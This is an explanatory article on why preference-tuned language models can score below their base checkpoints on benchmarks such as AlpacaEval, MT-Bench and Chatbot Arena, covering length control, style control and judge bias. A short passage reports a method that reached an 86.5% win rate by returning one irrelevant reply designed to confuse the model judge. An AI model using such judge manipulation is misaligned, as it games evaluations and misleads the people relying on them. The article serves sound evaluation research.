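# Why aligned language models can score below their base checkpoints on preference benchmarks

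## Base checkpoints, aligned models and preference benchmarks

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Companies turn one into an assistant by training it further, first on example instructions with good answers and then on judgements of which of two answers is better. To check whether the training worked, they often use a preference benchmark, which scores a model by how often a human or model judge prefers its answers, or how highly the judge rates them. The extra training usually raises that score by a lot, but in some comparisons the trained model scores lower than the model it was made from.

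In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found a small case of a model scoring lower after training on human preferences. They began with a model that could already follow instructions, asked crowd-workers to choose between pairs of its answers, and trained it further on the chosen ones. Crowd-workers then compared each version's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The model won 44.3% of these comparisons before the extra training and 37.9% after. A more elaborate method that learned from the same choices reached 55.1%, so the choices did hold useful information.

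When an aligned model scores below its base checkpoint on a preference benchmark, the result often depends on details such as the wording of the prompt, which judge is used, and the length of the answers. To interpret the result, readers need to know what training each model has had and how the score is calculated.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast amount of text, mostly web pages, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting each next token, a word or part of a word. The result is a base checkpoint. Given the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?", a base checkpoint treats the question as the beginning of a document. It may continue with an answer, but it may just as well add more questions, as if the document were a list of them.

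*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, continued a prompt instead of answering it. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more requests for stories. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. Over repeated tries, it answered the code question about half the time, so the base checkpoint had some of the ability but showed it unreliably.

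Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comes next. The model is still trained on next-token prediction, but the text now consists of instructions followed by suitable answers. After this stage, the model reliably treats a question as something to answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two replies to the sleep question that roughly illustrate this stage and the next, although they are examples of format and do not come from one model before and after tuning. The plain reply is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and having a quiet, dark bedroom.

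The other reply has a title, a numbered list of things to do tonight, a list of daily habits with the reason for each, a one-line rule for people in a hurry and a suggestion to see a clinician if the problem persists. Preference tuning pushes models towards answers like this one. It uses judgements of whole answers, so it can teach a model what to avoid as well as what to write.

The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers that the researchers used for instruction tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how much a contractor would like an answer, expressed as a single number. In the last step, the language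 model generated answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its instruction-tuned version. No human looks at the answers during this last step, so the model is trained on predictions of what people like, which can be wrong.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023, does not need a reward model. Developers take pairs of answers in which a judge has marked the better one, and adjust the model's weights to make that answer more likely relative to the worse one. They measure this change against the model as it was at the start of training. Lambert describes DPO as a simpler way to solve the same problem as RLHF. Many developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer,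 such as mathematics.

Researchers disagree about how much tuning adds to a model's abilities. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of its tuned GPT-3 models, suggested that tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. OpenAI's reason was that tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. If this is right, a good enough prompt might get similar answers from the base checkpoint, and part of the gap between the two models is in how easy they are to use. Lambert holds a similar view of light tuning but expects it to fail for frontier models, whose developers spend far more compute on the later stages of training.

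### What "base" refers to

Papers that compare a model before and after training often call the earlier version "base" or "unaligned". Either term can refer to a base checkpoint, which has had only pretraining, or to a starting checkpoint, which is the model that a particular round of training begins from. A starting checkpoint may already have been instruction-tuned.

Dubois, Li and colleagues use "base" in two senses in one paper. Their "base LLaMA model" is Meta's LLaMA 7B straight from pretraining, while their "SFT base" is the same model after instruction tuning on 10,000 examples. Human judges preferred the pretrained model in 6.5% of its comparisons and the SFT base in 44.3%. The model that fell to 37.9% after preference training scored below the SFT base but far above the pretrained model. Saying that preference training made it "worse than base" is correct only if "base" means the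 SFT base.

In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoid the confusion by naming three versions of a model: pretrained, finetuned (after instruction tuning) and aligned (after alignment training and reinforcement learning). They could test all three because they used Tülu 3, a training recipe whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI released the intermediate models. Outsiders can access only the final version of most commercial models.

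A base checkpoint may already have been trained on instructions. Many developers end pretraining with a short phase, often called mid-training, on a smaller, more selective dataset, and some include instructions with answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists every source used in this phase. Of the 100 billion tokens, 1.1% came from the instruction-tuning data of Tülu 3, an earlier model family from the same institute, and 5.0% came from Flan, an older collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions. Roughly another 8% consisted of thinking traces, which are step-by-step solutions produced by other models. The Tülu 3 portion alone contained 1.45 million documents, compared with the roughly 13,000 prompts OpenAI used to instruction-tune GPT-3.

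The Olmo developers deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces in the base model's training to prepare it for later tuning. To measure the effect, they compared a training mix containing these data with one of equal size without them. The average score on their tests for base models was 50.7 with the data and 48.8 without, and the mathematics score was 48.7 with them and 43.1 without. They also removed the special markers that chat models use to separate the user's turn from the assistant's. In trial runs, models trained on those markers printed them in their answers, and the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answer. The finished base checkpoint has therefore been trained on many instructions with answers, but never in the usual chat format.

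The preceding generation, OLMo 2, also had Flan in its mid-training data, as the composition tables in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) show. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two endings of one pretraining run that differed only in whether instruction data made up 7% of the text. Including the instruction data added about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, which is enough to reorder public leaderboards. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes models of 1.8 billion parameters that were pretrained on instruction-answer pairs from the start. For such models, it is hard to say what "before instruction tuning" means.

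A typical base checkpoint is still not an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Ministral 3 3B, a small recent model, on the same instruction, and the base version still continues the instruction as text. But when a recent base checkpoint does well with a little prompting, instruction data in its pretraining may be part of the reason. Results on GPT-3 and Olmo 3 differ in this respect, even if both papers use the term "base model".

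### How three preference benchmarks arrive at a score

Most of the comparisons use one of three benchmarks, or something modelled on them.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 fixed instructions | Stored answers from GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate from 0 to 100% |
| MT-Bench | 80 fixed questions, each with a follow-up | None in the usual version | GPT-4 | Average grade from 1 to 10 |
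| Chatbot Arena | Whatever users type | Another anonymous model | The user | Rating on a chess-style scale |

The 805 instructions in AlpacaEval come from *AlpacaFarm*, which drew them from five existing test sets and checked that models ranked in much the same order on them as on real requests to a public demo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the current procedure. The tested model and its opponent each answer an instruction. The judge receives both answers in random order and returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

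Suppose the test had five instructions, and the judge returned 0.95, 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. The mean is 0.44, so the raw win rate is 44%. The opponent gets the remaining 56%, and a model compared with itself would get 50%. Counting each judgement as a win or a loss would instead give two wins out of five, or 40%. The win rate is "raw" because it isn't adjusted for answer length. A length-controlled win rate estimates what it would be if both models' answers had the same length.

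AlpacaEval compares an aligned model and its base checkpoint separately with the same reference model, and researchers then compare the two win rates. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.7 points, so a gap of two or three points between two models is weak evidence of a real difference. The 6.4-point drop in the *AlpacaFarm* case would be unlikely to arise by chance.

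*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) introduced MT-Bench. In its usual form, GPT-4 grades each answer without comparing it with another model's. The follow-up questions test whether a model can keep up a conversation, which puts a base checkpoint at a further disadvantage unless the prompt shows it what a conversation looks like.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, and Arena since January 2026) type a request, receive answers from two anonymous models, and vote. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another is expected to beat it about 64% of the time. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues treat these ratings as the best available record of human preference and judge AlpacaEval by how closely it reproduces them, though they acknowledge that internet users may vote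 for surface features over accuracy.

Measured by agreement with people, a model judge is roughly as good as one more human judge. Zheng and colleagues found that strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Other studies found lower agreement. In *AlpacaFarm*, the simulated judges matched the majority of three crowd-workers 65% of the time, and a further crowd-worker matched it 66% of the time. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. These results are reassuring for averages over hundreds of prompts, provided that the model judge's errors do not share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

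### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Aligned models usually win such comparisons, as was already clear in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare GPT-3 with their tuned models, called InstructGPT, on requests from OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT won 85% of the comparisons, plus or minus 3 points.

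Two of the researchers competed for an hour each to find the best prefix for GPT-3, a short text with examples that would get it to follow instructions. Against GPT-3 with the winning prefix, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%, where 50% would be an even split. The researchers also worried that the test requests might favour InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier models of that type. They repeated the test on requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

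Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on Flan and, separately, on T0, a similar collection of language tasks, using about a million examples in each case. Contractors rated both versions above plain GPT-3 but about level with GPT-3 plus the well-chosen prompt prefix. The researchers' explanation is that such collections consist largely of classification and short question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. InstructGPT won 78% of its comparisons with the Flan version and 79% with the T0 version.

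After preference tuning with reinforcement learning, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests with fixed correct answers: SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage; and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, a loss of ability on some tasks that comes from alignment training. They worried that if aligned models are less capable, people have a reason to use unaligned ones.

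Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage reduced the score losses on every test. It put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but InstructGPT still trailed on DROP, a later version of SQuAD and translation. The contractors liked the resulting models about as much as the earlier ones. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the instruction-tuned model worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

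Later models show a similar pattern. Feng and colleagues tested the three Tülu 3 versions, which start from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The base checkpoint scored 38.1, the instruction-tuned model 26.7 and the final model 35.2. On GSM8K the scores rose at every stage, from 27.2 to 37.2 to 56.8. In this case instruction tuning lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score and the later stages recovered most of the loss, so blaming "alignment" as a whole is too imprecise.

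The alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues described was a drop in performance on tests with answer keys, which their reward model had never scored. InstructGPT won by a wide margin on preference, which it was trained for. When a model loses to its own base or starting checkpoint on a preference benchmark, it has done worse on the kind of measure its training was supposed to raise, so a trade of one ability for another does not by itself explain the loss.

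## How length control changes a win rate

AlpacaEval publishes a raw win rate and a length-controlled (LC) win rate for every model, and the two can rank a tuned model and its starting checkpoint in opposite orders. The LC rate comes from a regression on the judge's verdicts, and it depends on an assumption about why longer answers win.

Human and model judges both tend to favour longer answers. Preference tuning usually makes answers longer, so a tuned model can raise its raw win rate partly by writing more. Dubois and colleagues introduced the correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* to remove the part of the gain that comes from length.

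### The regression

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts p, the judge's probability that the tested model's answer is better, from the sum of three terms:

p = logistic( θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 1 gives 73% and a sum of −1 gives 27%.

Each tested model has a single model term, θ, which measures how much better or worse the model is than the opponent after the regression accounts for length and difficulty.

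The length term is φ · tanh(d / s). Here d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the opponent's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences, so d / s measures the gap in standard deviations. The tanh function limits the result to between −1 and 1. A gap of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, a gap of two becomes 0.96, and anything beyond that adds almost nothing, because another hundred words are unlikely to sway a judge who already prefers the longer answer. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length.

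The difficulty term is ψ · γ. Each instruction has its own γ, which reflects how hard it is for the opponent. For example, GPT-4 Turbo might be unusually strong on coding, in which case most models lose more often on coding instructions. The coefficient ψ measures how much the tested model's results depend on this difficulty.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the γ values once, from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model leaves the published scores unchanged. To get the LC win rate, they set the length term to zero and average what remains over all the instructions:

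LC win rate = 100 × average of logistic( θ + ψ · γ )

Like the raw rate, the result gives a model 50% against itself, and the scores of two opponents add up to 100%.

Length control uses the existing answers and judgments. The regression can separate the length effect, φ, from the model effect, θ, only because a model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the opponent's. If the model wins mostly when its answer is longer, φ is large. If it nearly always writes far more than the opponent, few comparisons involve answers of similar length, so its length-controlled win rate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

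### A reversal worked through

In an invented example with a single prompt and no difficulty term, a starting checkpoint writes an answer a little shorter than the opponent's. After tuning, the model writes a much longer one.

| | Starting checkpoint | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Length term | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Sum | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Raw win rate: logistic of the sum | 31.0% | 52.5% |
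| LC win rate: logistic of the model term | 37.8% | 33.2% |

If φ is 1 for both models, these length terms correspond to an answer about 0.3 standard deviations shorter than the opponent's before tuning and 1.1 standard deviations longer after it. The tuned model leads by 21.5 points on the raw win rate but trails by 4.6 points on the LC win rate.

Which model ranks higher on the LC rate depends on how the regression splits the tuned model's sum of 0.1 between the length term and the model term. If the true length term were +0.5 and the true model term −0.4, the tuned model's raw rate would still be 52.5%, but its LC rate would be 40.1%, and it would lead on both scores. A moderate error in φ can therefore create a reversal or hide one.

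Reversals also occur with real models, and in the other direction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper from Meta and New York University, reports both scores for Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Meta had already aligned, before and after a further round of DPO on 3,200 pairs of human-written answers. The average answer shrank from 296 words to 218. The raw win rate fell from 14.7% to 12.6%, while the LC rate rose from 13.9% to 23.3%. The raw drop is small enough to be chance, and the much larger LC rise comes almost entirely from the length correction.

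### Evidence for the correction

Dubois and colleagues tested whether a model could change its score by writing more or less. They told six models to "answer with as much detail as possible", or to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the verbose one. Its length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across the six models, length control reduced a standardised measure of the spread between prompts from 25% to 10%.

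The length-controlled win rate still varied with verbosity. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it rose from 21.6% with concise answers to 33.8% with verbose ones. This isn't necessarily an error, since an answer of only a few sentences may leave out something the user needed.

The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. A bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07, so this evidence is only suggestive.

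On the March 2024 leaderboard, preference-tuned open models lost the most places under length control. One of them, a Mistral model tuned by Contextual AI, averaged 2,521 characters per answer. Its score fell from 33.2% to 29.7%, and it dropped eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters. Its score rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it gained twenty places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open-model developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, since many of them could use AlpacaEval as a target during development. The ranking changes alone can't show whether the longer answers were also better.

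Finally, Dubois and colleagues tested whether the correction could be gamed. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate of this set was 3.7%. A plain version of the regression gave it an LC win rate of 25.9%, because almost every loss coincided with a very short answer and the regression attributed the losses to length. The researchers therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the LC win rate to 12.2% and had almost no effect on ordinary models. The corrected rate was still more than three times the raw one, even though most of the answers were useless.

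### When longer answers are better answers

The truncation attack works because the regression treats length as separable from quality. Removing the length term leaves a fair estimate of quality if judges like long answers for their length alone. But a longer answer may win because it contains more of what the user asked for, and then removing the length term also removes part of the quality.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length raises the win rate with an LLM judge mainly by adding information. A GPT-4 answer pasted three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons with ordinary GPT-4 answers. Long answers padded with unrelated detail also did badly, while answers to a prompt that asked for thorough coverage did well.

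They then compared the LC rate with human judgement. They recruited 25 people who work on language models in industry or research, divided the 805 pairs of answers into eight parts, and assigned each part to five people. In the main test, GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers under three prompts, with its ordinary answers as the baseline. GPT-4 Turbo was also the model judge.

| What the prompt asked for | Human win rate | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Human win rate, lengths matched |
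|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The raw rate stays within about five points of the human votes on the same pairs. For the concise answers, the LC rate is 24 points higher than the human votes. It also ranks the "detailed, relevant and logical" answers below the merely detailed ones, although people preferred the former. The correction can therefore reverse an order on which the human votes and the raw rate agree.

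This comparison is somewhat unfair to the LC rate, which is not designed to reproduce votes on answers of unequal length. Human votes on answers of similar length are a better standard, and Hu and colleagues also collected those, using a benchmark they call AdapAlpaca. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five sets of opponent answers, each covering a 200-word range of lengths, up to 1,000 words. AdapAlpaca compares each tested answer with an opponent answer in the same length range and reports an ordinary win rate, with no regression.

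On these matched pairs, human raters gave GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers a win rate of 29.6%, so the LC rate of 35.2% was about 6 points too high instead of 24. The LC rate for the "detailed, relevant and logical" answers was still more than 9 points too low, and the LC rates still ranked the answers in the wrong order.

The LC rate overrated concise answers from other models even more. Llama 3 70B's concise answers won 5.7% of the human votes in the ordinary comparison and 7.2% with lengths matched, but their LC rate was 25.7%. For Qwen1.5 72B, the human rates were 9.2% and 8.6%, and the LC rate was 31.0%. For both models, the LC rate still ranked the two detailed prompts in the same order as the human votes. If the LC rate similarly overrates terse starting checkpoints, some of its drops after tuning may come from the length correction rather than from worse answers.

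Hu and colleagues also compared their five sets of opponent answers with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary ones. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the answers, so a perfect correction would put each set near 50%, unless the word limits made the answers worse. The raw rate rose from 20.7% for answers averaging 146 words to 71.2% for those averaging 708. The LC rate stayed much closer to 50%, rising from 43.8% to 54.3%. For the longest set, which averaged 913 words, the raw rate was 67.0% and the LC rate fell to 36.2%. The correction seems to work reasonably well in the middle of the range but to overcorrect for very long answers.

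Matching lengths avoids the regression but has its own weaknesses. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model told to write a certain number of words may write worse than it normally would. The length bands are also wide, so a 30-word answer can still be compared with a 190-word one.

With this method, the researchers tested Tülu 2, an open model family, before and after DPO. In the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO lengthened the average answer from 204 to 283 words. It raised the win rate by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and by 3.2 points on matched pairs. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. By these figures, extra length accounted for about a third of the gain in the smaller model and a sixth in the larger one.

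### Putting the length in the prompt

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* describes another way to avoid the problem. Many requests don't indicate how long the answer should be. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for two sentences or several pages. The researchers therefore added a maximum word count to 802 AlpacaEval instructions.

For each instruction, the word limit is the length of the shortest of the ordinary answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. That shortest answer is also the opponent. A tested answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, the judge compares the two answers without seeing the limit.

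The top models on this test differed from those on the standard benchmark. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the word limit 49.3% of the time and won 29.2% of its comparisons. Llama 3 70B Instruct exceeded it 10.2% of the time and won 38.5%, although its LC win rate on the standard benchmark was 34.4%, against GPT-4 Turbo's 55.0%. The score therefore depends on both answer quality and the ability to keep to a word limit, so a model can score badly just by exceeding the limit.

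Unaided base checkpoints won far fewer comparisons than their aligned versions. Llama 2 70B won 0.6%, compared with 11.3% for Llama-2-70B-Chat. Llama 3 8B, whose answers averaged 1,935 words, won 0.2%, compared with 22.5% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. When a base checkpoint simply keeps writing, the judge's length preference is a minor reason for its low win rate.

The test also casts doubt on the 9-point LC gain that Llama-2-70B-Chat made after extra DPO. With length limits in the prompt, its win rate went from 11.3% before the extra DPO to 10.4% after, a drop that chance could easily explain, even though it broke the limit less often.

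The researchers also found that length instructions could still change the length-controlled (LC) win rate. They trained a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct to obey word limits, then varied the limits and recorded its ordinary LC rate. With the same weights, the rate ranged from 23% to 29%. A difference of a few LC points between two models may therefore reflect how close each model's responses are to the length that scores best under the formula.

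### Style control on Arena

Chatbot Arena's operators had a similar problem with human voters. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the style control they introduced in August 2024. Arena ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every chatbot a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. With style control, the prediction also uses the differences between the two answers in token length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists.

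For each feature, the operators divide the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The operators estimate the models' strengths and the style effects together, then rank the models by strength.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, while the other three coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models were otherwise equal, a length advantage of one standard deviation would give the longer answer about 56% of the votes. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational and that length might correlate with real quality, for instance when a model writes out its reasoning.

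*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) later applied the method to Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts with responses judged by a model, and again found that length was the strongest style factor. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025.

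Answer length can matter a lot between models that share a base checkpoint. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the same NVIDIA base checkpoint to train into an assistant. People then compared the models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, with NVIDIA's own aligned version as a reference. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. This share was 57% when the two answers were close in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

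Without style control, NVIDIA's version was rated 1,182 and the best agent-trained model 1,161. With style control, they were rated 1,094 and 1,095. The agents then trained their models further on the votes. In a second set of ratings, NVIDIA's model led that agent's model by more without style control, 1,134 to 1,041, but trailed slightly with it, 1,054 to 1,061. In 65 direct comparisons from an extra round, people chose NVIDIA's model 39 times and the agent's model 18 times. Whether the models are equally good depends on whether length and formatting count as part of a good answer.

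In the first round, one agent's model gave very short answers, with a median of 61 tokens. After the extra training, its median was 508 tokens, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's to 35 below. Style control is meant to remove the effect of length, so either the longer answers were really better or the correction was too weak. The votes are consistent with both explanations.

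The estimated style effects also changed between rounds. In the first round, Huang and colleagues estimated larger coefficients for list items (0.29) and bold text (0.22) than for length (0.17). In the second round, the coefficient was 0.39 for length and about zero for bold text. Long answers tend to have more lists and bold text, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects from that of length.

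In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found the same problem in a much larger dataset of about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, collected by Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. When they adjusted for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 models moved by at least ten ranks.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether the adjusted ranking was any better by comparing both rankings with measures of ability that do not use votes. The raw ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the fully adjusted ranking correlated at 0.64. The comparison covered 38 models, so the difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that removing style reveals ability. They recommend publishing both rankings and propose experiments that change an answer's presentation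 while keeping its content fixed.

### Judges that favour text like their own

Length control doesn't remove other biases of model judges, such as a preference for their own writing. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave them 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus 28.2%. All three judges still ranked the five models they compared in the same order.

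*Play Favorites* (2025) measures this bias with a regression that includes human scores, so that a model isn't counted as biased for rating its own answers highly when they really are better. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also overrated answers from other models in their family. Adding a term for length barely changed the estimates.

This bias could affect comparisons of a model before and after tuning. Developers often tune models on answers or preferences from a GPT model, and AlpacaEval's judge is also a GPT model. If tuning makes a model's text more like the judge's, its score may rise for that reason, and the LC rate will not remove the gain. The bias would normally help the tuned model, so it is a poor explanation for a lower score after tuning.

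The choice of judge can also change which of two models ranks higher. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) used up to four judges to test 15 model orderings expected from public rankings and developers' product tiers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held for every judge that evaluated them. In one case, the judges agreed under one of Ayyagari's two length adjustments but not under the other.

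Judges can also be deliberately manipulated. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues reached an LC win rate of 86.5% by giving every instruction the same irrelevant reply, designed to confuse the judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds no correlation between judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

### How well the scores match human rankings now

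The correlation of 0.98 with Arena dates from early 2024 and has not held up. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared several benchmarks with Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models from April 2025. The rank correlation with Arena was 0.76 for AlpacaEval's raw win rate and 0.75 for its LC win rate. Length control did not improve the correlation, even though the human ranking was also adjusted for length.

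Some individual errors are large. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, had an LC rate of 44.9%, above the 39.2% of Llama 3.1 405B, but Arena ranked Gemma 74th and Llama 22nd. Arena-Hard did better, with a correlation of 0.91 for its raw score and 0.88 with style control. Liu and colleagues found that all benchmarks of this kind matched Arena less closely than when they were released, and suggest that stronger models are harder to tell apart. They also note that Arena is an imperfect standard, because its data collection is opaque and may be biased.

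Preference benchmarks often can't reliably separate models ranked next to each other. Ayyagari scored ten models on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench and found that, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be reliable. Most of this uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, so a perfectly consistent judge would not remove it. Many comparisons of a model before and after tuning involve gaps this small.

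The best recent evidence for model judges comes from Huang and colleagues, whose ten models all started from one base checkpoint. WildBench uses a model to judge responses to about 1,000 real user requests. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings before style control, compared with 0.85 for Arena-Hard. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, but such benchmarks can evidently rank different tunings of one base checkpoint much as people do. They did not run AlpacaEval, so their result does not show whether its LC rate can too.

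## Prompted or resampled base models against tuned models

Researchers have tried to close the wide gap between unaided base checkpoints and their tuned versions without changing any weights, either by writing a better prompt or by choosing output tokens differently. In 2023, the URIAL prompt put two base checkpoints slightly ahead of their official tuned versions, but the tuned versions won when other researchers repeated the comparison on MT-Bench. In 2025, a sampling method gave a base checkpoint a small lead on AlpacaEval over a version trained on mathematics.

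### Showing a base checkpoint what an answer looks like

A base checkpoint is likely to answer a new question helpfully if its prompt already contains questions followed by helpful answers. Han (2023) tried this with Llama 2 in *In-Context Alignment*. For each of 300 test prompts, a search program found about nine similar questions in a collection of 9,716. Han placed these questions and ChatGPT's answers to them before the test prompt. GPT-4 then compared Llama 2's answers with those from text-davinci-003.

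The base Llama 2 13B model won 11.4% of comparisons with the prompt alone, 62.9% with randomly chosen examples and 78.4% with similar ones. The last result was below the 84.1% for Meta's chat version of the same model, but slightly above the 75.3% for the smaller Llama 2 7B chat model. Against ChatGPT, a stronger opponent, the 13B base model with examples won or drew 38.0% of comparisons, and its chat version won or drew 58.0%.

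Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, replaced the search with one fixed prompt, URIAL. They had compared base and tuned models token by token and found that the differences were mostly in stylistic words, which suggested that a prompt could supply the style. URIAL opens with general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, to give well-structured and detailed answers, and to decline controversial requests where necessary. These are adapted from the instructions Meta recommends for its Llama 2 chat models.

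The prompt then gives three questions with answers. The questions are how best to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT because they had noticed that people often disliked plainer answers, even correct ones. The renewable energy answer has a friendly greeting, a numbered list with short explanations, a summary and an offer to answer more questions. The answer to the torture question is a refusal, with sympathy and a suggestion to go to the police or talk to someone.

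The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and is the same for every request, so a computer can process it once and reuse the result.

### URIAL's scores

Lin and colleagues assembled 800 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and LIMA (a small instruction dataset) and 200 harmful requests from two safety collections. GPT-4 graded each answer to an ordinary request from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. ChatGPT graded the answers to harmful requests on safety. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six grades.

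| Base checkpoint | No examples | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Without examples, the base checkpoints were far behind, even with a simple template that marked where the question ended and the answer should begin. The kind of example also mattered. Llama 2 7B scored 3.18 with ordinary examples and 3.72 with examples that a search program picked for each request, both well below the 4.33 it reached with URIAL's three fixed examples.

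Two of the three prompted models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, beat their tuned versions. Mistral 7B's official version had received only instruction tuning, so that comparison doesn't test preference tuning. Meta had used both instruction tuning and RLHF on its Llama 2 chat models, so Llama 2 70B is the only prompted model that beat a preference-tuned one, with a lead of 0.07 on a five-point scale.

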